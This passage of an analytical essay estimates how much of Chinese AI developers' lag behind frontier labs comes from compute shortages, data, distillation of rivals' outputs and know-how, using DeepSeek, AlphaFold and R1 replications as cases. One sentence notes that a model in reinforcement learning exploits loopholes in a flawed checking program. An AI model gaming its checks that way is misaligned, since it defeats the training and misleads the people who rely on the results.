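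Compute predicts the capability of a single model rather poorly. Qwen3-Max used over three times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, but they have almost the same score on Epoch AI's index (145.3 and 145.1). This is partly because Kimi K2 Thinking reasons at length before answering and the version of Qwen3-Max on the index does not. xAI's Grok 4 scores 147.4, below GPT-5's 150, yet Epoch AI speculatively estimates that it used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than seven times as much as GPT-5. Measured against Grok 4, Moonshot's compute shortage would be worth 17 months. R should therefore be calculated from the model that set the frontier, even if another model had a larger training run.

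DeepSeek's R1 is the most famous case of a rival getting strong results from little compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and makes a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. R1 appeared in January 2025, four months after the first version of o1. If two models are equally capable, only better methods can make up for a difference in compute, and if methods reduce the compute needed by 6x a year, a tenfold saving takes 15 months. So either R1 was less capable than o1, OpenAI had finished o1 long before announcing it, the o1 estimate is too high, or DeepSeek had better methods or help from other models' outputs. Several of these are probably true. Epoch AI places R1 close behind o1 only "on some benchmarks".

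DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives enough detail to estimate the compute used to pre-train V4 Pro. The model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token (a word or part of one), and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token, so pre-training took roughly 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro roughly matched GPT-5 eight months after GPT-5's release. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 took 6.8 times as much compute.

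Comparing the two gives a rough compute factor for DeepSeek:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over eight months | Compute needed to match GPT-5 with the leader's methods (FLOP) | DeepSeek's compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | 3.3× | 2.0 × 10^25 | 0.5 |
| 16× | 6.3× | 1.0 × 10^25 | 0.9 |
| 60× | 15× | 4.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 |

At 6x a year, DeepSeek used half the compute that a developer with the leader's methods would have needed, so the compute shortage explains more than the whole lag. At 16x, DeepSeek was about as efficient as the leader, so the shortage explains the whole lag. DeepSeek looks less efficient than the leader only at 60x, in which case missing skill could explain part of the lag.

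The estimate for V4 Pro leaves out post-training, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields and then merged their abilities into one model. Training compute also doesn't account for how long a model thinks when answering. DeepSeek reports that V4 Flash, which took about a quarter of V4 Pro's pre-training compute, gets comparable results on reasoning tasks when allowed to think for longer, but does worse on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks.

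### When a small developer looks unskilled

Some methods save more compute the larger the training run. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360x since 2012. Measured in logarithms, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, both of which save more at larger scale.

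This affects the conversion because the formula assumes that efficiency gains come with time and reach everyone at once. If those gains came entirely from running known methods at a larger scale, a rival with a tenth of the compute would have to wait until its runs were ten times larger to get them. With compute growing fivefold a year, that would take 17 months, the same as if methods had not improved at all.

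A method that saves compute only at large scale can also make a developer look less skilled than it is. Suppose the leader finds a method that halves the compute needed at 10^26 FLOP but saves nothing at 10^25. A rival training at 10^25 gains nothing from it, however skilled its staff are. The leader's tenfold advantage in compute becomes effectively twentyfold, worth 10.6 months at the 6x rate instead of 8.1. An analyst who allows only for the tenfold difference in chips will wrongly attribute the other 2.5 months to know-how.

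It is unclear how often this happens among today's developers. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained for the comparison had 29 million parameters, so they extrapolated their figures for large runs over several orders of magnitude. All the leading developers also switched to transformers long ago. When the same team compared modern transformers with ones that lacked most improvements made since 2017, the savings hardly changed with scale. Their work shows that scale-dependent methods mattered a great deal in the past, but it is weaker evidence that such methods separate OpenAI from DeepSeek now.

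### Chips as a way of acquiring skill

Developers learn to train large models partly by doing it, so a chip shortage one year can leave them with less skill the next. Epoch AI's essay on software progress quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer that has only enough chips for small trials cannot tell which innovations will fail at large scale.

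The rule for dividing compute between model size and data shows how small trials can mislead. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase both equally. Later researchers traced the earlier mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team tested. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the newer rule multiplied effective compute by 3.7 at 2023 scale. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, a developer still using the older rule would be nearly five months behind. The newer rule is now published, but finding it took a great deal of experiment compute.

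Suppose a rival is short of chips in 2025 but has as many as the leader in 2026. If its staff have missed a year of large experiments and still need twice as much compute as the leader for the same result, it will be about two and a half months behind even though R is now 1. By the definition in the first section, those months count as missing tacit skill, since the leader's skill would remove them. But the chip shortage caused them, and more chips in 2025 might have prevented them. Anyone estimating the share due to skill should therefore state whether they count only current compute shortages or past ones as well.

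### Whether scarcity makes developers efficient

Epoch AI argues that compute matters most in deciding who can compete at the frontier. A better method helps a rival catch up only if it helps the rival more than the leader. If both can use it, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold, and the leader can copy the rival's methods, especially when the rival publishes them. Many of the most important advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of chips. Even a rival that understood the leader's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

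The opposing argument is that developers with few chips have to use them well. They also risk less by trying an unusual design, because a failed run wastes less compute, while a leader planning a much larger run may prefer a method it trusts. DeepSeek is the usual example. When working with a million tokens of text, V4 Pro uses 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a tenth as much memory to store the text it has processed. These savings apply to running the model, but they should also reduce the computation needed for reinforcement learning, since much of that consists of letting the model attempt tasks. But DeepSeek published the design, so the leaders can adopt it.

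Scarcity may well have made DeepSeek more efficient, but DeepSeek would need to be several times more efficient than the leaders to make up for a tenfold shortage. The V4 Pro estimate at 6x a year suggests a twofold advantage, worth about two and a half months. Training on a leader's outputs would produce the same apparent advantage, so compute figures alone cannot show that DeepSeek's own methods were better.

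## Allowing for data and for training on a rival's outputs

An estimate of a rival's missing skill will be too high if it ignores the rival's poor data, and too low if it ignores distillation, which is training on the leader's outputs. Suppose a rival lags by eight months and a compute shortage explains five of them. If the rival also has worse training data than the leader, the data may account for the other three months, which an analyst who ignores data will attribute to missing skill. Now suppose the rival's data are as good as the leader's, but distillation saved it three months. Without distillation it would have lagged by eleven months, so six months are due to missing skill, and an analyst who ignores distillation will find only three.

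A developer short of good data has more reason to distil, so both errors may affect the same estimate and partly cancel out. Buck and Anders note that developers probably used a lot of distillation to train open-weight models, so the gap in capabilities understates how far behind their algorithms are.

### Which data a rival can buy

Text for pre-training is the easiest kind of data to obtain, since anyone can download much of the public web. Filtering it is harder, and involves deciding which pages to throw away, which to repeat and how much computer code to mix in. If a rival's text is poor because its staff filter it badly, the rival lacks know-how rather than data. The data term of the subtraction should include only shortfalls that the leader's staff couldn't have fixed, such as a lack of good text in some language.

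Expert demonstrations are worked examples that specialists write, such as a lawyer's corrections to a contract or a programmer's fix for a bug. A company can buy these fairly directly. In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, published in his newsletter Interconnected, Xu (2026) argues that China has no data advantage in developing frontier models. But he also describes supplying data as a low-margin business that is easy to enter, and he expects Chinese suppliers to meet whatever demand arises. If he is right, a shortage of demonstrations should mean some expense and delay for a Chinese developer, but the delay shouldn't last for years.

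A reinforcement-learning task needs a problem, a computing environment for the model to work in, and usually a program that checks the result. Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that finding problems is now often the hardest part of preparing worked examples, especially problems with environments that can later be reused for reinforcement learning. A developer can pay contractors to write tasks or ask another company's model to write them, but the judgement to tell which tasks are good is harder to buy. If the checking program has a loophole, the model will learn to exploit it, and staff who have seen this happen before are more likely to notice the problem.

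User traffic is the record of what customers ask a model to do and how they react to its answers. It is the hardest kind of data to buy, because a developer normally gets it by having customers. Xu rates Xiaomi's data from its devices and ByteDance's video data at least as highly as Apple's or Google's, but neither is an obvious substitute for records of people programming with an AI agent. Other companies' traffic can sometimes be bought. Anthropic alleges in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company to collect the conversations. It suspects Xiaomi of offering a free trial of its own model partly to gather developers'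 requests, which Xiaomi then replayed through Claude.

There seems to be no published estimate of how many months a rival loses through worse data. In principle, a data shortfall can be converted into months like any other factor that raises the compute a rival needs. If worse data mean that a rival needs 1.5 times as much compute for the same result, that sets the rival back 1.8 months when effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 1.4 months when it grows 30-fold. But the 1.5 is only an illustration, and without a real figure the effect of worse data stays in the remainder attributed to know-how.

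### How much a model learns from another's outputs

The most detailed figures come from an experiment that DeepSeek conducted openly. It used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 worked examples, roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. Epoch AI gives the scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

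| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME, which is harder. MATH alone would make it seem that distillation can transfer nearly everything to a tiny model. The scores also don't show how much distillation added, since the Qwen models could already do some mathematics. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given result several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. It finds such a large difference between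 two tests suspicious and looks for evidence from wider sets of benchmarks.

One such piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build. It outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of the training pipeline, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. The figure also leaves out the compute used to run the teacher models. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, another article by Lambert, the Olmo team used millions of GPU hours to generate synthetic data.

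OpenAI's "mini" models, which the company distils from its larger ones, are another example. Based on their speed, Epoch AI thinks they could plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the larger models. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge, and casual voters may not notice gaps in that knowledge.

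These examples measure different savings, tokens in one case and parameters in another. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a rival needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a threefold saving equals about five months of growth and a fivefold saving about seven. If it grows 30-fold a year, they equal about four and six months.

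Even a threefold saving may overstate the contribution of the leader's outputs, because the experiments compare a model that had a teacher with one that had none. If OpenAI and Anthropic had blocked every query from China, Chinese developers could still have learned from open-weight models or from larger models of their own. In the Qwen experiment, both teacher and student came from Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The subtraction should therefore count only the advantage of the leader's outputs over the next-best teacher, which must be smaller than their advantage over no teacher.

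### Anthropic's allegations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic said it identified the developers by matching IP addresses, payment patterns and other records, and traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. In its September report, Anthropic accused more developers and gave much larger numbers.

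| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – | – |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
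| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. It says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Z.ai allegedly used much of its access to clean up material it had already collected. The table also covers different periods for different developers, so it is a poor guide to which of them relied on Claude most.

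Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about a later accusation, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. In July, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to an unnamed US official cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The same article reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. The review leaves little doubt about the general practice,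 but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's figures for any one company.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for chip export controls, which it says the findings support. Outsiders can't inspect its account records. But the details are specific enough that they would be embarrassing if false. For example, Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

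Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, go further than Anthropic in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is evidence of effort and doesn't show how much the resulting models improved. Some of their dates are also hard to accept. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 would still fall outside the stated period.

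In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attack". He wants to stop developers from breaking into protected parts of a model's output, but worries that the phrase will discredit distillation in general, which academics and ordinary companies need. For estimating a rival's skill, a month saved by distilling through a fraudulent account counts the same as a month saved through a paid one.

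### What copied outputs can and cannot supply

Lambert doubted from the start that the copying mattered as much as Anthropic suggested. He thought the 150,000 exchanges in the February accusation would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, and guessed that they came from a small team most of the company didn't know about. But he thought Moonshot and MiniMax could have copied enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the two would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's set of worked examples contained 20 billion, and Lambert thought a set ten times larger would be very reasonable.

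He expects the benefit to be largest when a developer enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which US developers are far ahead. A rival could give its own model a start by collecting some problems, getting a leading model to answer them, and training on the answers. He says that getting close to the level of Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would still take a great deal of work, because the rival would have to generate and filter more examples and then run extensive reinforcement learning.

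Reinforcement learning is the main part of training that a rival cannot copy, because the model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute that reinforcement learning uses. The published recipes fit this account. In Lambert's summary, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on worked examples and then ran reinforcement learning across coding, vision, reasoning and agent tasks. Z.ai gave GLM-5 three stages of reinforcement learning after its worked examples. Lambert thinks that as this part of training grows, distillation contributes a smaller share of a model's final ability.

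Training on a rival's outputs also takes skill. Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly makes the student model worse. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and the teams that built the leading fully open sets of reasoning examples have had great difficulty switching to stronger teachers. Lambert calls this "fundamentally a research problem" and suspects that Chinese developers have become good at it. So two rivals with the same access to Claude could shorten their lags by very different numbers of months. An estimate that adds all of those months back attributes them entirely to the leader's outputs, although some of the more skilful rival's gain came from its own ability.

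Lambert first made this case when Anthropic had alleged only 16 million exchanges. At his figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, although much of that may be repeated context rather than new answers. Anthropic also describes uses of Claude other than copying its answers. It says Alibaba used Claude to help develop reinforcement-learning environments and advance its research on model architecture, and that Z.ai used it to write tasks and score training data. Lambert's point that a model must make its own attempts does not apply to this kind of help, which can speed up reinforcement learning itself.

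Lambert still held this view when K3 came out. He thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 appeared too late for Moonshot to train K3 on its outputs, whereas the US agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train it. Neither side has published evidence that settles this. Lambert's timing argument is strong for the early stages of K3's training, since Fable 5 came out only weeks before K3, but a developer could still add some Fable 5 examples near the end.

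The two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than their language suggests. Epoch AI thinks a several-fold saving is possible but calls its own evidence shoddy. Lambert accepts that the data are useful, but he does not think distillation is crucial to the Chinese developers' post-training and doubts that its effect can easily be expressed as a time gap. A saving of 1.5x to 3x would fit both views.

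### Looking for the months that distillation saves

Comparing a rival's scores on public and held-out tests does not reliably show how much it gained from distillation. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be more likely to do well on a specific set of benchmarks and less well in general. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro did trail by much more on the held-out tests than in mathematics. But a developer that never distilled and only practised on public benchmarks would show the same pattern. Distillation can also improve abilities that nobody targeted. Anthropic reports from its own research that distilling a frontier model can help a student model in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. Some of the gain from distillation would therefore show up on held-out tests too, and a rival that did equally well on both kinds of test could still owe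 several months of progress to it.

Stylistic traces can help identify which model's outputs a rival trained on. Analysts compare the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often and use them to draw a family tree of models. One such tree suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Some models introduce themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text word by word. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, partly because it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on data from DeepSeek's. A model can also pick up another's phrases from ordinary web pages that people wrote with its help. Even if analysts were certain which model a rival had trained on, they couldn't tell from that how many months the rival saved.

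Cutting off distillation comes closer to an experiment. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that new safeguards have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. If distillation had cut the compute rivals need by a factor of three, losing it should add four or five months to their lag. The effect would appear slowly because rivals keep the data they have already collected. A measured lag also can't grow by more than a day each day, so a five-month increase would take at least five months to show.

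However, this cut-off probably did not fully stop distillation. IBTimes UK relays a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot responded by switching to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and relied heavily on its outputs for their latest models. Nobody has verified this publicly. It would be consistent with MiniMax's alleged switch between Claude models within a day, which suggests that distillers can replace one teacher model with another quickly. Anthropic also measures only the copying it can detect, so part of the apparent fall might reflect better-hidden copying. A useful test would require all the leading developers to cut off access at about the same time.

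In his essay, Xu predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback that hurts independent start-ups most and large technology companies least. If he is right, such a test should show Moonshot's lag growing more than Alibaba's after a cut-off, and then shrinking again. Anthropic's allegation that Alibaba ran the largest distillation campaign seems to conflict with this prediction, although a company may copy a great deal without needing to.

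A leader sometimes withholds a finished model from general sale, so rivals can't train on its outputs. An analyst could measure how long rivals take to match that model and compare it with how long they take to match released ones. If they normally need six months but need ten for the withheld model, the extra four months are an estimate of the time that training on a leader's outputs saves. Both periods have to be measured from the date the leader finished the model, not the date it released it.

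Claude Mythos Preview seemed like a good test of whether a rival could catch up without training on Anthropic's outputs, but the test ended too soon. Anthropic used the model internally and published evaluation results, and Buck and Anders noted that Anthropic had no plans to release it. But Fable 5, which is slightly more capable, was on sale by the time K3 came out, and K3 had not yet matched either model. From then on, a rival that reached Mythos Preview's level could have done so by training on Fable 5's outputs.

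Longer periods of withholding would still be hard to interpret. Rivals can keep querying the leader's older models, and if Lambert is right that the strongest model is often a poor teacher, they may lose little. A small difference would then show only that they had a good substitute. A large difference could also mislead, because a leader is more likely to withhold an unusually big advance, which takes longer to match whether or not anyone can copy it.

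Leaders also withhold particular abilities. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards degraded the results, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. An analyst could compare a rival's lag in fields where the leader blocks answers with its lag in other fields. K3's relatively weak results on cyber tasks could reflect effective blocking or Moonshot's putting more effort into coding, so a useful comparison would need to cover several developers and several fields.

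### The combined calculation

Distillation in effect reduces the rival's compute shortage. If it cuts the compute needed by a factor of D, a shortage of R has the same effect as a shortage of R ÷ D, so that with the conversion from the previous section

remainder = lag − 12 × ln(R) ÷ ln(g) + 12 × ln(D) ÷ ln(g)

The calculation has no term for data because no figure is available. With a tenfold compute shortage and 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute, the compute delay is 10.2 months. If distillation saved the rival no compute, an eight-month lag would leave a remainder of 8 − 10.2, or about −2 months. If distillation cut the compute needed threefold, the delay would be 4.9 months shorter and the remainder about +3 months. A fivefold cut would shorten the delay by 7.1 months and raise the remainder to about +5 months.

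| Lag in months | Growth in effective compute (g) | No distillation | Threefold saving | Fivefold saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15× | −2 | +3 | +5 |
| 8 | 30× | 0 | +4 | +6 |
| 6 | 15× | −4 | +1 | +3 |
| 6 | 30× | −2 | +2 | +4 |
| 2 | 15× | −8 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | 30× | −6 | −2 | 0 |

*Know-how remainder in months for a tenfold compute shortage, rounded.*

A negative remainder means that the rival did better than its compute and copying would predict. It may have better methods than the leader, in which case a remainder of −3 months at 15-fold growth would make it about twice as efficient. But the analyst may also have overestimated the compute shortage, missed some distillation or used too short a lag. In the two-month case, the most likely mistake is that the lag is too short, because distillation would have to save a factor of 6.4 to bring the remainder up to zero at 15-fold growth,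 and that is more than Olmo 3's upper bound.

For an eight-month lag at 15-fold growth, the remainder is positive if distillation saves more than a factor of 1.6. That threshold falls within the range of 1.5 to 3 that is consistent with both Lambert and Epoch AI, so they could agree on every other number and still disagree about whether the rival lacks any know-how. At 30-fold growth, the remainder is close to zero even without distillation, and almost any saving makes it positive.

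Distillation can raise a rival's scores on public benchmarks without improving its model's ability. An analyst can correct for this by measuring the lag on held-out tests, which makes the lag longer. The analyst should then add back only the months that came from real improvements in ability, since adding back the months from inflated scores would count them twice.

The errors in the separate terms are large compared with the result. With a lag of four to eight months, a compute shortage of five to twenty times, a distillation saving of up to fivefold, and growth of 15 to 30 times a year, the remainder can range from −9 to +8 months. The extremes are unlikely because they require every error to shift the remainder in the same direction, but a remainder of two or three months is well within the uncertainty.

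Even a reliable figure of +3 months would combine the effects of tacit skill, written secrets and talent, and a data shortage could explain all of it. In the example of an eight-month lag and a threefold saving, the remainder falls to zero if worse data force the rival to use 1.8 times as much compute as it would need with the leader's data.

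## Separating written secrets from experience by timing replications

Researchers can separate the written secrets in the know-how remainder from the tacit skill by comparing how long other teams take to replicate a result before and after its developers publish the recipe.

Suppose a team knows only that a result is possible and takes nine months to reproduce it. A comparable team has the full recipe, meaning the paper, code, data and settings, and takes four months. The written information was therefore worth five months. If the training run itself takes a month and a half, the team with the recipe spent two and a half months on everything else, and tacit skill could not have saved it more than that:

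value of written information = time without the recipe − time with the recipe

upper limit on tacit skill = time with the recipe − bare running time

Experience would probably save less time than the upper limit, because experts also need time to set up the code and prepare the data. The calculation assumes the team has enough chips and data. Otherwise, it would count time spent waiting for chips as a delay caused by inexperience.

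A rival usually doesn't have the recipe. Experience may then be worth more than this limit, because an experienced engineer can often guess a setting that the leader has kept secret. In the example below, experience saves one and a half months with the recipe but four months without it.

| Team | Time without the recipe | Time with the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 9 | 4 |
| Experienced | 5 | 2.5 |
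| Saved by experience | 4 | 1.5 |

*Months, with invented figures.*

The first section's definition of the delay due to missing skill leaves the rival's access to written secrets unchanged, so that delay is the four months. Replications from a public recipe can therefore show that inexperienced teams execute known methods quickly, but they can't rule out a larger skill gap where the methods are secret.

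### AlphaFold 2 before and after publication

AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind first presented it in late 2020 at CASP14, a contest in which teams predict protein structures without seeing the answers. Outside teams tried to match it both before and after DeepMind published the method.

*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists what DeepMind told the meeting. AlphaFold 2 worked directly from sets of related protein sequences, rather than from statistics derived from them. It used attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate distant parts of a text. It passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances, and refined the positions of the atoms directly. DeepMind trained all these parts together.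 Epoch AI notes that the specific architecture, the loss functions (the measures of error that training minimises) and the training innovations remained unknown until DeepMind's paper came out on 15 July 2021.

Baek and colleagues published their own system, RoseTTAFold, on the same day, about seven months after DeepMind's presentation. Without a published method to follow, they had tried many ways of passing information between parts of the network. TM-score measures how closely a predicted structure matches the real one. Epoch AI read the average scores off a chart as 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

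Seven months overstates how long it took to reach 80.3%, because RoseTTAFold had been running in a public blind test since 15 May. It understates the time needed to match AlphaFold 2, which RoseTTAFold had not done. Some of the ten-point gap may come from hardware. Memory limits forced Baek and colleagues to train on pieces of large proteins, and Epoch AI estimates that they used about half of AlphaFold 2's training compute (1.4 × 10^21 FLOP against 3 × 10^21). DeepMind reported running several chips for days for a single prediction, whereas RoseTTAFold could produce one in about ten minutes on one chip after a database search. Inexperience is a less likely explanation, since the laboratory that built RoseTTAFold had come second at CASP14.

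Another team matched AlphaFold 2 using the published method. *OpenProteinSet* describes how the developers of OpenFold, an open reproduction, followed DeepMind's training procedure on 44 chips. On 90 protein domains from the next contest, OpenFold averaged 73.8 on GDT-TS, another measure of structural accuracy, and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenFold's developers had some help, since they used AlphaFold 2's own weights to generate part of their training data. But they did not have DeepMind's training code or training data, which were not released, according to *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*.

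A strong team fell well short of AlphaFold 2 before its method was published, and OpenFold's developers matched it using the published method, which suggests that the written information was valuable. Estimating how many months it saved would require knowing when OpenFold's developers started. Their training data included protein structures up to December 2021, so this training run began at least four and a half months after DeepMind's paper. Some of that time may have gone into difficult work, but some may have passed before anyone took up the project.

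### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI kept the key details of o1's training secret, yet DeepSeek released R1 only four months after o1, and Epoch AI notes that several other developers followed within months. DeepSeek may have taken longer than four months, since it may have been working on reasoning models before o1 appeared. It had already published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm it used for R1, in 2024. DeepSeek may also have had help from o1 itself. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) cites media reports that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models.

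Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic took much less time, reimplementing reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Epoch finds this believable, but no one has publicly confirmed it. It is also unclear what Anthropic had after two weeks, and a small trial in which a model begins to check its own reasoning takes much less work than a model ready for sale.

If the rumour is true, Anthropic's experience may have made up for the missing recipe, but Anthropic may also have known more of the recipe than outsiders did. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), Shawn Wang, one of the podcast's hosts, was asked how knowledge leaves the leading laboratories and answered that people who had studied or worked together talk at parties in San Francisco. A developer in Hangzhou would hear less of this gossip. Comparing DeepSeek's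 four months with Anthropic's two weeks therefore doesn't isolate tacit skill, even if both figures are correct.

### Repeating R1 from its paper

*DeepSeek-R1*, which DeepSeek published on 22 January 2025, describes how R1 was trained. DeepSeek started with thousands of worked examples in a conversational style and then applied reinforcement learning, followed by another round of each. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to reproduce the results. It notes that DeepSeek did not release its training data or the settings for these stages, so the replicators had only part of the method.

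One of the most informative attempts is *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, which appeared on 17 March, less than eight weeks after DeepSeek's paper. The team started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which DeepSeek had also used in an experiment, so pre-training was the same for both. DeepSeek's version scored 47% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, while the team's first attempt with plain GRPO scored 30%.

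GRPO compares the model's answers to the same problem, 16 in this case, and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. The team raised the score by changing the details:

| Change, added to those above it | Problem with plain GRPO | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | It penalised sound reasoning for being long | 36% |
| Let unlikely words gain probability faster | The model's answers became nearly identical | 38% |
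| Penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | The penalty for length was abrupt | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | Each token in a long answer counted for less | 42% |
| Replace problems that the model always or never solves | The model learned nothing from them | 50% |

For example, GRPO's usual settings let a word's probability rise by at most 20% in one update. A 1% probability could rise only to 1.2%, so the model rarely learned to try anything unusual. The team raised this limit to 28%. The final version beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps.

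*DAPO* suggests that DeepSeek's paper may have omitted critical details. If DeepSeek's engineers knew about the training problems and left them out, the fixes were written secrets or could easily have become so, but if they avoided the problems by habit, the fixes were tacit skill. The ByteDance team needed skill to notice that a run was going wrong and work out why, but anyone can now copy its code and settings. Much of the advantage of knowing these fixes may therefore have lasted only a couple of months.

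If the team started when DeepSeek's paper came out, missing experience delayed it by less than eight weeks, since that period also includes the training runs and the search for details DeepSeek had left out. But the team may have started earlier, and ByteDance is a large company whose researchers are not beginners. The task was also much smaller than building R1. None of the reinforcement-learning replications that Zhang and colleagues list started from a model with more than 32 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek started from the far larger V3. These replications therefore provide little evidence about the skill of running such training across a very large number of chips, where an inexperienced team may well lose the most time.

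Many other replications are even less useful for timing because they trained on R1's own outputs. Two of them, AM and Light-R1, trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen models that scored about 73% on AIME 2024, matching DeepSeek's own distilled model. Their speed measures how quickly a team can distil R1 rather than build it. Of the distillation projects in the survey, only Light-R1 and LIMO explicitly report removing the test problems from their training data.

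DeepSeek later published a version of its paper in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a supplement that includes a chapter on training details. A team that started after that had more published detail to work from than the ByteDance team did. Comparing early and late replications could show how much the extra information helped, but only after accounting for everything else that became public in the meantime.

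### GPT-3 and the cost of inexperience

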